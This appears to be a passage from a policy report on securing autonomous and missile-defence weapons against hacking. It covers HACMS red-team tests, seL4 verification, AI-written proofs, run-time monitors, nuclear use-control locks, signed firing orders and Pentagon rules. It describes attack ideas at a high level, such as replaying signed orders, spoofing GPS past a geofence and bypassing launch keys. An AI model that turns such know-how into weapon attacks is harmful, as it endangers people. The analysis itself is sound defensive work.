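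### Who gains when patches are slow?

AI may help defenders more than attackers because a weapon's owner has the source code, the design documents and real hardware, while most attackers have none of these. If both sides use equally good AI, the owner should find more of the flaws, and can look for them before the weapon enters service. The software also contains a limited number of flaws, so each correct repair leaves fewer for attackers to find, unless new versions add more.

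Open-weight models can also help defenders. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Many weapons are systems of this kind. AISI notes that organisations can host such models privately, with no data going back to the developer, so a contractor could use one to inspect secret code.

Slow patching weakens this case, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. The average number of flaws waiting for repair equals the number found per year multiplied by the average time, in years, to fix each one. If a programme finds 40 a year (an invented figure) and takes six months over each, about 20 are open at any time:

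40 × 0.5 = 20

If AI finds ten times as many flaws and patching does not speed up, 200 will be unpatched at any given time. To get back to 20, the programme would have to fix each flaw in about 18 days, slightly less than the 21-day deadline that one programme's officials described to GAO.

A weapon's owner is better off knowing about unpatched flaws in its software, even if the list is long, because the flaws are there either way. How dangerous they are depends on whether attackers can find them too. Attackers may not be able to find flaws in secret code, but if a flaw is in a commercial component, anyone can use the published patch to locate it. AI can help an attacker compare the old and new versions of the component and write an exploit while the weapon's owner is still testing the patch.

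AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. That lag of four to seven months is long enough to update an office network but may be too short to test and install a patch for a weapon, so an attacker with an open-weight model might catch up before the weapon is patched.

AI speeds up attacks more than repairs partly because mistakes do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker whose exploit fails may be able to try again, unless the attempt sets off an alarm. A faulty patch could stop a battery from firing during a raid, so people have to test every patch, however quickly AI writes it. Automatic checks are not enough, because wrong patches passed them in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Stanton similarly worries that an AI agent allowed to change military networks could cut the communications of soldiers under fire.

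Weapons already in service are therefore likely to become more vulnerable for some years, mainly through their commercial components and the networks around them. New weapons could become safer if their makers use AI to look for flaws while the design is still easy to change. AI can also help write computer-checked proofs, which may eventually replace some of the slow testing.

The clearest gain for non-state groups is skill, which they can now get by downloading an AI model. They still have to get access to the weapon, learn how it works and find something to practise on. Owners can make those tasks harder without waiting for a patch, for example by removing unused software and connections and by vetting staff. Dubber and Lazar also recommend non-digital backups for critical infrastructure, so that it can keep working when its computers fail. In a weapon, a physical switch that disconnects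 the launcher can prevent a launch even if an intruder got in through a flaw that nobody else has found.

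## A helicopter built to resist hackers and the limits of proof

Patching removes flaws one at a time, and nobody knows how many are left. Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee, though only for limited amounts of software. It uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a stated specification for every possible input. DARPA tried it on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. A red team had been able to take over a small drone and a helicopter, but after engineers rebuilt the software, it could no longer reach the flight controls of either.

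### The aircraft before the rebuild

HACMS aimed to stop remote attackers who knew everything about the vehicle except its secret keys. The red team could read the design documents and all the source code but could not touch the aircraft. The programme also assumed that the hardware worked correctly. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains that DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because an attacker can attack many vehicles remotely at once.

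The red team began with six weeks of unrestricted access to the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. It connected to a quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then took control of the aircraft. Researchers at White Sands had misled a drone with false navigation signals, but the red team sent commands that the quadcopter accepted as its operator's.

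The helicopter was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, which flies itself but has room for two pilots. In 2013 the red team gained enough access to its computers that they could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by researchers who worked on the rebuild. Boeing had designed it for safety rather than security. Safety engineers mostly plan for parts that fail at random, and a random failure is very unlikely to produce a valid command to fly somewhere else.

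### Rebuilding the quadcopter

HACMS had three 18-month phases. In the first, researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a programming language that prevents memory errors. These errors let a program read or write outside the memory meant for it, and attackers often use them to run their own code.

The researchers then proved that the new software has no memory errors, discards every message that is malformed or lacks proper authentication, and eventually acts on every genuine message that reaches it. The third property is necessary because a drone that ignored all messages would still have the second. None of the three guarantees that a message will arrive, since an enemy can still jam the radio.

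The red team spent another six weeks trying to break in wirelessly, again with the source code, and failed. A DARPA testing expert said the rebuilt quadcopter was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". But it could do less than the original. For example, it had only about 80% of the original's ability to navigate between GPS waypoints. Software with fewer functions has fewer places to attack, so comparing the security of the two is slightly unfair.

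In August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker conference, and invited attendees to attack it. They failed too, according to Gernot Heiser (2021), one of the kernel's developers. He does not say how many people tried or for how long, so the six-week tests are better evidence.

### How seL4 contains an intruder

Replacing all of an aircraft's software is rarely practical, so in the second phase the researchers left some unverified software on board and tried to stop it from harming the rest. They gave the quadcopter two computers, as in the helicopter. A flight computer kept the aircraft stable, and a mission computer handled the camera, the flight plan and communication with the ground.

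The mission computer ran seL4, a formally verified kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and has unlimited access to the hardware, so a flaw in it can undermine every other program on the computer. seL4 contains only about 10,000 lines of code because it leaves most of an operating system's work, such as running devices, to separate programs.

Programs on seL4 can affect one another only through capabilities. A capability is a record that identifies something, such as an area of memory or a message channel, and specifies what its holder may do with it. The kernel stores these records itself, so a program cannot forge one. If the camera program has no capability for the flight software's memory, an intruder who can run any code in the camera program still cannot change that memory.

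On the quadcopter, the camera software ran under the Linux operating system in its own partition, a sealed-off section of the computer. A small security program checked that each command from the ground was authentic. Only this program had a channel to the part of the computer that passed messages to the flight computer. An intruder who controlled the radio software could not use it to give the aircraft orders, because that software had neither the secret keys nor a direct route to the flight computer.

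The researchers then gave the red team root access (complete administrator control) to the Linux partition, to simulate an attacker who had already broken into the camera software. After six weeks with the source code, the red team had not broken into the vehicles remotely or escaped from the partition. In one test, it attacked while the quadcopter was flying and destroyed the camera software, but the aircraft kept flying normally.

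The helicopter passed a similar test in February 2017. It took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, and flew its course autonomously with a safety pilot aboard. During the flight, hostile camera software and a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the helicopter's safe operation, and the pilot never touched the controls.

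These tests are more convincing than most of the penetration tests GAO reviewed, because DARPA's testers had more time and knew the whole design. But DARPA paid for both the defence and the attack, and the tests covered flight controls rather than a weapon.

Containment would also make slow patching less dangerous. An intruder who exploited a zero-day flaw in the camera software would gain control of the camera partition and little else, so the owner could take longer to test a patch. Flaws in the security program or in seL4 would still need urgent patches.

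### Adding protection to an existing system

Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the helicopter themselves, although they were not specialists in proof. They first moved the existing mission software, unchanged, into a virtual machine, which is a program that imitates a computer. This added no security, because all the software still shared one virtual machine. They then divided the software among several virtual machines, with limited communication between them. Finally, they rewrote the most critical parts as small programs that ran directly on seL4, and left the camera software in its virtual machine.

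Fisher and colleagues compare this with strengthening an old building against earthquakes. The same approach might improve weapons already in service, but only if their software can be divided into separate parts. A fire-control program in which every part constantly changes the same data would be hard to divide. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the method works less well when security depends on many trusted parts or on large ones.

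Speed is another concern, since Aegis completes an engagement in seconds. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how the rebuilt helicopter handled. A fire-control computer would need an upper limit on response time, and researchers have calculated one for seL4.

### What the proof of seL4 states

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) compared the kernel's C code with its specification, which states what the kernel should do. They proved that the code does only what the specification allows.

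The proof works one step at a time. Let *s* be a state of the code and *σ* the matching state of the specification. The researchers had to show that:

if *s* matches *σ*, and the code can move from *s* to *s′*, then the specification can move from *σ* to some *σ′* that matches *s′*

If the two descriptions match at the start and each step preserves the match, they always match. The code therefore cannot do anything the specification forbids, no matter what requests it receives from other programs. In particular, the kernel can never crash or get stuck in an endless loop, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

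Later proofs showed that, under the specification, a program cannot read or change another program's data without permission. For some processors, further proofs cover the machine code that the computer runs, so they would reveal an error introduced by the compiler when it translates C into machine code.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, but the proof took about 20. Nine of those went into general tools and methods, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. Ordinary use and early work on another version had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the main verification effort began, and the proof uncovered another 144.

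Klein and colleagues expected that a similar kernel would need only six person-years of proof, because the tools now existed. If the effort grew in proportion to the 8,700 lines of C, a program of one million lines would need:

1,000,000 ÷ 8,700 × 6 ≈ 690 person-years

The real figure would probably be higher, because the parts of a large program interact in more ways. This is why HACMS verified a small core and isolated the rest.

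The seL4 project says that in more than 15 years of tests and use, nobody has found a place where the verified code departs from its specification. In that time, people found small defects in every kind of kernel code that the proof left out. The project benefits from a good record, but it publishes the code and the proofs, so anyone can look for a counterexample.

### A firing command that obeys the rules

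A proof is only as good as its specification. Suppose that a launcher's software must obey this rule:

*The software launches a missile at time* t *only if the launcher is armed at* t *and an order with a valid signature has arrived at or before* t.

Engineers might prove that the software never breaks this rule, yet it could still fire at a friendly aircraft. Suppose that at 10:00 an officer arms the launcher and sends a signed order to fire at track 17, a hostile drone. The missile destroys the drone. At 10:20, with the launcher still armed, the computer reuses the number 17 for a friendly helicopter. An intruder who recorded the officer's order sends it again, and the software launches a second missile at the helicopter.

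The software met its specification, because the launcher was armed and an order with a valid signature had arrived. The intruder reused a recorded order that was already signed, and so did not need the secret key. The specification did not require that an order permit only one launch, that it expire, or that it apply to one particular object rather than to whichever object currently has that number.

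A better rule would allow a launch only if an unused order for the same object had arrived within the last ten seconds and nobody had since cancelled it. This would stop the repeated order but still allow a launch if the computer reclassified the object as friendly during those ten seconds. A gap like this is easy to close once someone has thought of it, but the proof checker can't detect that a requirement is missing.

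Both rules also have the opposite weakness, since software that never fires would satisfy them. HACMS avoided this problem on the quadcopter by proving that the aircraft acts on genuine messages. A launcher would need a similar rule, such as one that a valid order produces a launch within two seconds. The designers would then have to decide what happens when that rule conflicts with one that forbids firing.

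Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say their proof shows only that the code has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They reply that the specification is shorter and simpler than the code, so people can check it more easily. That is true, but people still miss errors. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a collection of programming problems with formal specifications that is used to test AI systems. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, although CLEVER's creators had accepted every one. Engineers would presumably check a launcher's specification more carefully, but that specification would also be much longer.

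### What has to be true for the proof to hold

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions on which the kernel's proofs depend. A complete weapon would need further ones, because the kernel cannot know whether an order is wise or whether a radar echo is real. The table gives five important assumptions and what could happen if they are false.

| Assumption | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as the proof's model predicts | A tampered chip, or a memory error caused by a cosmic ray, changes data in a way the model does not allow |
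| The boot code, which starts the computer, loads the right software correctly | The computer starts with an altered kernel, or in a state that the proof does not cover |
| The configuration gives each program only the access it needs | A technician gives the camera program access to the firing software, and seL4 faithfully enforces that mistake |
| Holders of secret keys are honest and keep them safe | An insider signs an unauthorised order, or a thief uses a stolen key |
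| Sensor data are true | Correct software aims at a false track, as it might with a spoofed signal |

The first assumption covers devices that can write directly to memory. Such a device could bypass the kernel's checks and overwrite the kernel, so engineers must verify the software that controls the device or use hardware that restricts it. Configuration also includes choosing a kernel version, because seL4's proofs apply only to certain versions. People have found defects in an unverified version for computers with several processor cores.

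Failures of this kind have happened in CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. Researchers tested it and other compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs across all of them. Fisher and colleagues explain that the CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware. Testing that took about six years of computing time found no errors in the verified part.

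People describing HACMS have sometimes ignored this distinction. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) quotes an engineer at Rockwell Collins, the contractor that led the work on the aircraft, as saying his team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker". The proofs covered only particular properties of particular programs. The researchers also assumed that nobody could guess the keys, and they argued informally, without a computer-checked proof, that the separate guarantees together made the aircraft secure.

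Verified software would prevent a non-state group from using attacks that depend on programming mistakes, which AI has made easier to find. It would protect less against an insider who cooperates with the group. A technician with a signing key, or with permission to change the configuration, could directly undermine the assumptions behind the proof.

### From the helicopter to the field

During the last phase of HACMS, researchers studied how to use its methods in other military systems, including small ground robots, driverless transport vehicles, satellites and networked weapons. Each study produced a report, and in some studies the researchers also tried the tools on part of the system. DARPA later funded Cyber Assured Systems Engineering, a programme to build security into the design of military systems, and PROVERS, which aims to make proof tools usable by non-specialist engineers.

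DARPA (2025) reports that the tools have since reached parts of the US government and the defence industry. One confirmed military product is AltaCrypt, a secure communication device based on seL4. Several defence forces use it, according to UNSW's *Trustworthy Systems*. AltaCrypt is not a weapon, and none of these accounts describes a missile battery whose fire control runs on verified software.

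Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* reported plans in 2025 to test software built with formal methods on the Reaper, an armed drone. A supporter quoted in the article argued that the extra work at the start would practically eliminate debugging and so save money overall. Klein and colleagues' estimate from seL4 was less favourable. They calculated that even a second kernel would take eight person-years with its proof, twice as long as they would expect for a conventional kernel with no such guarantee. Proof could still save money on a weapon, because flaws are expensive to find and fix after deployment.

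### Proofs written by Claude

AI has sharply reduced the work of formally verifying software. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem published computer-checked proofs that Claude had written for 123 open-source software libraries, collections of ready-made code that many programs share. The project took a few weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most projects.

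The project started from existing fuzz tests, which can try only a sample of the possible inputs. Even a 20-byte input has about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need more than 10³¹ years to finish. The project turned each test into a statement that the program finishes normally on every input below 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote a proof of each statement, and a program called Rocq checked it.

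Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and wrote fixes for them, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) ("Anthropic develops a technique for formally verifying existing software with AI"). One was a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total, 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof.

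People can trust the proofs without trusting Claude's reasoning. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that the checker rejects invalid proofs and makes the AI system try again, so it doesn't matter if the system writes nonsense. The checker is a small program, which people can examine much more thoroughly than an AI model.

But the proofs cover much less than seL4's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they apply to only 239 particular ways of using the libraries. They also assume a simplified model of Linux and of RISC-V, an open processor design, and cover only programs that do one thing at a time. Most importantly, they show only that a program does not crash, so its answers could still be wrong.

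The Patriot battery's computer at Dhahran did not crash as its clock error grew, so a proof of this kind would not have revealed the problem. An attempt to prove that the radar always searched in the right place would have failed and exposed the error, unless the specification assumed, as Army officials did, that crews never ran the system for long.

Proofs that a program won't crash could still be valuable in a weapon, especially for software that reads messages from outside, because attackers often exploit memory errors in such software. Many computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete program on an x86 processor. AI models produced the proof with guidance from human experts.

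AI may also help engineers patch weapons faster. Fisher and colleagues note that a computer can rerun a proof after a change and find the places that need updating. If AI then updates the proof, engineers could learn quickly whether a patch has broken a verified property. They would still have to test the patch on real radars and launchers, which may behave differently from the model.

Fisher and colleagues advised in 2017 against verifying existing code, because it is easier to write a program and its proof together. Claude's work suggests that this advice is becoming less important, at least for simple properties. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the hard part is now deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if customers still need expert help. But the wrong specifications that Sosso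 and colleagues found support this view.

### Why learned components are harder

People can usually state exactly what hand-written software should do. A sorting program should put a list in order, and a kernel should deny access to programs without permission. The purpose of a neural network that recognises vehicles in camera images is easy to describe in English but very hard to state mathematically. Nobody has a formula that separates every possible image of a tank from every possible image of a tractor, and if one existed, the designers could use it instead of the network.

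Researchers therefore usually prove weaker properties, such as robustness. For a particular image *x*, they might prove that a classifier *f* gives the same answer for every slightly altered image *x′*:

*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) whenever *x′* differs from *x* by no more than *ε*

This would rule out an attack that changes an image too slightly for a person to notice, but it does not show that the original answer was right. A network that classifies a tractor as a tank, and continues to do so after every small change, still counts as robust. The property also applies only to images close to *x*, so it does not cover a new landscape, a different season or a patch large enough to exceed *ε*.

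The problem gets worse as networks grow. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given image. With 300 units, there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations, and practical networks have far more units. Verification tools can rule out many combinations at once, but proving even robustness for a large network can take too long.

A verified kernel can still isolate a learned component, just as seL4 isolated the helicopter's camera software. If an attacker uses a malicious image to crash the neural network, the damage stays in one partition. But the kernel does not block a false identification, because it passes through the permitted channel as ordinary data.

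### Monitors that can say no

One answer is to let the complicated software propose actions and have a simple program reject any that the system must never take. This program is called a run-time monitor because it checks the system's behaviour while the system is running. It only has to recognise forbidden actions, not tanks, so it may be simple enough to specify and prove correct.

HACMS added a geofence monitor to both aircraft. It kept each aircraft inside a defined area by overriding any other software that would have flown it out. On the helicopter, the researchers proved that the monitor met its specification, and seL4 protected it from tampering. In the final demonstration, neither malware loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker nor malware hidden in a camera before delivery could make the helicopter leave its area. The monitor therefore gave some protection against attacks by insiders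 and suppliers, which HACMS had originally left out of its scope.

A geofence has to act before the aircraft reaches the boundary. If the aircraft flies at speed *v*, needs time *t* to turn round, and may be wrong about its position by up to *e*, the monitor should step in at a distance of at least:

*v* × *t* + *e*

If an aircraft flies at 30 metres a second, takes three seconds to turn and has a position error of up to 10 metres (all invented figures), the monitor must start the turn at least 100 metres before the boundary. If an attacker spoofs the GPS signal and shifts the measured position by 500 metres, the aircraft can cross the boundary even though the monitor works exactly as proved. A monitor therefore needs a data source that the attacker does not control, such as inertial sensors.

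On a weapon, a monitor might block any launch towards a hospital, a civilian air route or an area with friendly troops. It could also cap the number of launches per minute, which would limit the damage if an intruder or a software error started a series of them. These rules would not guarantee that each permitted shot was right, because a launch at a false track in an area where firing is allowed would pass all of them.

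Vetoes are also riskier on an air-defence weapon than on a helicopter. A helicopter that stays inside its area can usually hover or land safely, but an air-defence battery has no safe way to stop during a raid. An attacker who can't make the battery fire might instead feed the monitor false data so that it blocks every launch. The designers could let the crew override the monitor with a physical switch that no software can operate, which would prevent an intruder from imitating the crew.

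## Locks and rules on who may fire

Unlike a monitor, which can stop a weapon from firing at certain places, a lock stops it from firing at all until someone with authority releases it. The most ambitious locks are the permissive action links (PALs) on American nuclear weapons, which are coded switches inside the bomb or warhead that prevent a detonation until someone enters the right code. Missile-defence crews can use only some of the same ideas because they may have only seconds to fire.

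### Why nuclear weapons got locks

Around 1960, American inspectors visited NATO bases in Europe where allied pilots sat in aircraft loaded with American nuclear weapons. At a German airfield, the only visible sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a rifle. The sentry said he would shoot a pilot who tried to take off without permission, and one of the inspectors told him to shoot the bomb instead.

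Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, explains that the main worry behind PALs was physical capture, although many people assume they were meant to restrain rogue American officers. The United States wanted to keep control of weapons held by its allies, and of weapons so close to the East German border that Soviet-led forces might overrun them. A PAL therefore has to withstand an attacker who has the weapon and plenty of time, which is a harder requirement than most computer security has to meet.

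### Guessing the code or going round the lock

The first nuclear locks were mechanical combination locks with three digits. Later electronic versions used codes of six or twelve digits and disabled the weapon after too many wrong entries. The permitted number of tries is not public. If a six-digit lock allowed ten, a thief who guessed ten different codes would have this chance of success:

10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in 100,000

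The same ten guesses would open a four-digit lock one time in 1,000 and a twelve-digit lock one time in 100 billion. The limit on guesses matters as much as the length of the code. Without a limit, someone who entered one code a second could try every six-digit code in under 12 days.

A thief with 100 weapons would get 1,000 guesses and so have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of unlocking at least one, whether or not the weapons share a code. If they do share one, a correct guess also unlocks every other weapon that wrong guesses have not disabled. Newer PALs accept several codes so that one message can unlock a whole group of weapons, but this also makes a leaked code more damaging.

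The other danger is that someone will bypass the lock. In 1961, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory gave up on making an indestructible lock and instead designed weapons that would ruin themselves if anyone tampered with them. Some locks sit deep inside the weapon, behind a skin that causes irreparable damage if pierced. The aim was to defeat even a thief who had the design drawings and the skills of a national laboratory.

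Nuclear weapons also have interlocks against accidents. Two switches, called strong links, keep electrical power away from the detonators. One closes only after a specific input from the operator, and the other only after the weapon has gone through the motions of a real flight. Engineers require the chance that an accident closes either one to be below 1 in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the chance that both close is:

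1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

This figure applies to fires and crashes, not to theft. The coded lock is inside the weapon's tamper-resistant barrier, but Bellovin points out that the signals for intent and flight come from outside it, so an attacker could presumably fake them.

### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer and later a prominent scholar of nuclear command, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set the missiles' unlock codes to 00000000 until 1977. The Air Force denied this in 2014, telling Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Gilmore (2014), in *nuclear arming codes*, quotes another contributor to a cryptography mailing list, who thought a reply Blair published in December 2013 was probably the most authoritative public account.

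Bellovin accepts that the codes were set to zeros, but says they belonged to a "use control system", which regulates the missile, not to a permissive action link (PAL) inside the warhead. The zeros did not surprise him, because the Pentagon worried a great deal that a faulty lock or procedure would prevent a launch in wartime. In *When your security is too secure*, Bellovin (2025) adds a political reason. Senior generals thought President Kennedy too young and too liberal, and took his order to install locks as a sign that he distrusted them. In this account, the Air Force introduced real codes only after Blair told Congress about the zeros.

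The claim therefore depends largely on one well-placed witness, and the service he accused has denied it. Ten random guesses at an eight-digit code have a one in 10 million chance of success, but if he was right, anyone who started with the most obvious code would have opened the lock at once. GAO's testers got into weapons the same way, by using default passwords that nobody had changed.

### Two people, two keys

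Before the codes, launch crews had to turn two keys, several metres apart, within a few seconds of each other. According to Bellovin, crews worked out that one person could turn both with a spoon and some string, so two turned keys did not prove that two people had agreed to launch.

Dividing a code between two people is stronger, provided that neither part gives away the rest. When two officers each know half of a four-digit code, either of them has only 100 possibilities left to try. A better method is to give each officer a random-looking number and use the sum as the code. For example:

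175,640 + 307,273 = 482,913

(If the sum has more than six digits, the lock ignores the first digit.) An officer who knows only 175,640 learns nothing about the code, because adding the other number could produce any of the million possible codes. This would stop a single corrupt insider, but not two who cooperate or one who tricks a colleague.

### Why missile defence cannot copy this

A nuclear launch order comes from the president, and the unlock codes can travel with it. The process takes minutes, and a delay is usually better than an unauthorised launch. For an air-defence crew, delay is usually the greater danger, because a missile flying at 2,000 metres a second covers 20 kilometres in the ten seconds it might take to receive and enter a code.

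For decades the Navy had no coded locks even on its submarines' nuclear missiles, because submarines are hard to reach by radio and the risk of capture at sea was low. It relied instead on procedures that involved most of the crew. An air-defence battery may also be hard to reach, since it must expect an enemy to jam its communications just when it needs them.

A lock can prevent an unauthorised launch, but it can also jam and leave a raid undefended. Suppose, using invented figures, that a battery without a lock has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an unauthorised launch, that a lock would prevent it, and that the lock would jam in one raid out of 100. With one raid a year, the lock would prevent 0.001 unauthorised launches a year and cause 0.01 undefended raids. It would be worth having only if an unauthorised launch were at least ten times as harmful as an undefended raid. Launching a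 nuclear missile would obviously be that harmful. Launching an interceptor that protects a city probably would not, although a shot at a full airliner might come close.

Locks that shut a weapon down after too many wrong codes are especially risky. A permanent shutdown stops a thief from using a stolen bomb, but an intruder could enter wrong codes on purpose to disable a battery's launcher during combat, which is much easier than making it fire.

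### What missile defence can use

Missile defence can still use locks if people open them before the raid. At the start of an alert, a headquarters could send a code that allows a battery to fire for the next few hours, within a set area and at particular types of target. Similarly, the PALs in nuclear bombs were unlocked before bomber crews on alert took off, but the crews needed a further code to release the bombs.

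Limiting the hours when a battery is enabled protects mainly against an intruder who strikes at a random time. If the battery were enabled for two hours a day, such an intruder would find it locked eleven times out of twelve. But a patient intruder can wait for the alert, and in a long war the battery may be enabled almost all the time. Releasing a lock can also cause a launch, at least in Hawley's account of the 2003 loss of the F/A-18 near Karbala, in which taking the launchers off standby was enough to make one fire. Releasing a lock is safe only if the computer then requires a fresh decision about any track it accepted while the lock was closed.

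Physical interlocks transfer best to weapons with autonomous fire control, because a person can operate them quickly and software cannot operate them at all. An example is the keyed switch that disables the launchers on an Aegis ship. The switch blocks any hacked launch command, but only while it is off.

Two-person control is too slow for each shot but suits decisions that a crew makes in advance. A military could require two officers to approve any change to the engagement rules, any switch to automatic mode and any software update, so that an insider working alone could not quietly loosen the criteria for classifying a track as hostile. Self-disabling designs could also make sense for weapons that an armed group might carry off, such as shoulder-fired missiles, since their owner loses little if a stolen weapon stops working.

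### What a signed order guarantees

Cryptographic authorisation avoids most of the delay because a computer can check an order's origin in well under a second. In the first of two common methods, headquarters and the launcher share a secret key. Headquarters uses the key to compute a short tag from the text of the order, and the launcher repeats the calculation on the text it receives. The tags will not match if even one character has been changed or if the sender does not know the key. An attacker who guesses a 128-bit tag has about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of getting it right.

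The weakness is that every launcher holds a key that can also create orders. Someone who captured one launcher and extracted its key could command all the others that use the same key. Digital signatures, the second method, remove this danger by using a pair of keys. Headquarters signs orders with a private key, and each launcher holds only the public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. Work on nuclear locks and on cryptography overlapped early on. Gilmore notes that Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, helped create PALs, and mentions an unproven allegation that people working on the locks invented public-key cryptography before its academic inventors did.

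Both methods guarantee only that someone who held the right key approved this exact text. An intruder may still replay an old order unless it contains an expiry time or a number that the launcher accepts only once. A signature also doesn't protect against a disloyal key holder, a hacked signing computer or a false track. In automatic engagement, there may be no separate order to sign for each shot. Headquarters can sign the rules, but that signature doesn't cover the tracks the radar supplies afterward.

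### What AI has found in cryptography

Digital signatures depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In late 2026, AI systems began to produce new results about these problems. Anthropic and OpenAI reported in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they had found weaknesses and had told the US government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. Outsiders therefore do not know which methods are affected or whether any weapon uses them.

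Many digital signatures rely on American elliptic-curve standards that some people had long suspected of containing a back door, because the National Security Agency had never explained where certain starting numbers came from. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that Claude traced the numbers to an ordinary random number generator, which makes a back door much less plausible.

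If someone did break a signature method, they could forge orders without stealing a key or recruiting an insider. They would still need a way to deliver the order to the launcher and a launcher ready to fire. The larger difficulty is that weapons stay in service for decades and are slow to update. A designer can allow for this by making the signature method replaceable and by requiring two signatures that depend on different mathematics. If each method had a 5% chance of failing during the weapon's life, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing both would be:

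0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

The Pentagon already has to replace many of its cryptographic methods because large quantum computers could break them. Its quantum strategy of June 2026 sets deadlines for adopting cryptography that should resist them (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon's quantum strategy ‘a first step’ in preparing for the future*). The replacements have had fewer years of scrutiny than the methods they replace, so AI might find flaws in them too. Shared-key tags are less exposed to both quantum computers and AI, and a launcher could require one in addition to a signature.

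### Directive 3000.09

Locks and signatures enforce rules about who may fire. The main American rule for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It is best known for requiring designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them.

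The directive covers hacking as well as malfunction. Under the 2012 text, designers had to minimise failures that could give unauthorised parties control of a weapon. If a drone with a semi-autonomous weapon lost its communications link, for example through jamming, the weapon was not to choose targets that an operator had not already selected. The revised text calls for cybersecurity and protection against tampering in proportion to the harm that interference could cause. Its definition of a failure includes the effects of cyberattacks, jamming, spoofing and tampering with the supply chain.

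These aims are sensible, but they leave most of the hard choices to the designers. The directive does not specify a lock, a number of independent sensors or a level of resistance that a red team must confirm. It also does not require the senior review for operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles or staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks, a category that includes much of missile defence. The exemption is understandable, since such weapons have existed for decades and mostly shoot at missiles, but the Patriots that destroyed two friendly aircraft in 2003 were of this kind. Exempt weapons must still meet the general design requirements and the separate rules for cyber testing.

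### The UN principle on hacking and spoofing

International rules are weaker. In 2019, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed 11 guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. Under principle (f), governments that develop or buy such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards such as "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", and the risk that terrorist groups will acquire the weapons (quoted in van de Pol, 2021, *Weaponssecurity, comply or explain*, master's thesis, Leiden University).

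The principle is not binding, and a government could comply by considering the risk and then doing nothing about it. It mentions terrorists only as people who might obtain a weapon, though its wording on hacking is broad enough to cover terrorists who hack a weapon they do not have. The convention's expert group later discussed elements of a possible agreement, with a mandate to report to a review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a stronger text.

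van de Pol argues for common standards, with shared definitions, more transparency and some means of ensuring compliance. Otherwise, governments in a hurry may field autonomous weapons before they have adequate security policies. Compliance would be the difficult part. An inspector who wanted to confirm that a launcher resists hacking would need its code and design documents, which are what an attacker would most like to steal. States could more easily agree to test their own weapons and describe their methods without publishing the results, as the Pentagon partly does.

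### Zero trust stops short of the trigger

The Pentagon's most detailed security rules concern zero trust, an approach that assumes an intruder is already inside the network. The Pentagon's ordinary computer networks must achieve 91 minimum outcomes by the end of fiscal 2027. In November 2025, it published guidance for operational technology, the computers that control or monitor physical equipment. The guidance lists 105 activities, of which 84 are the minimum and 21 are for a more advanced level.

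The Pentagon's zero-trust guidance for operational technology seems to leave out the most dangerous equipment. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon posts guidance on implementing zero trust for operational technology* reports that the controls can apply to a weapon's power source, for example, but not to its internal targeting or firing systems. An intruder might therefore face strict checks at the generator but much older protections at the fire-control computer, although other cybersecurity rules still cover that computer.

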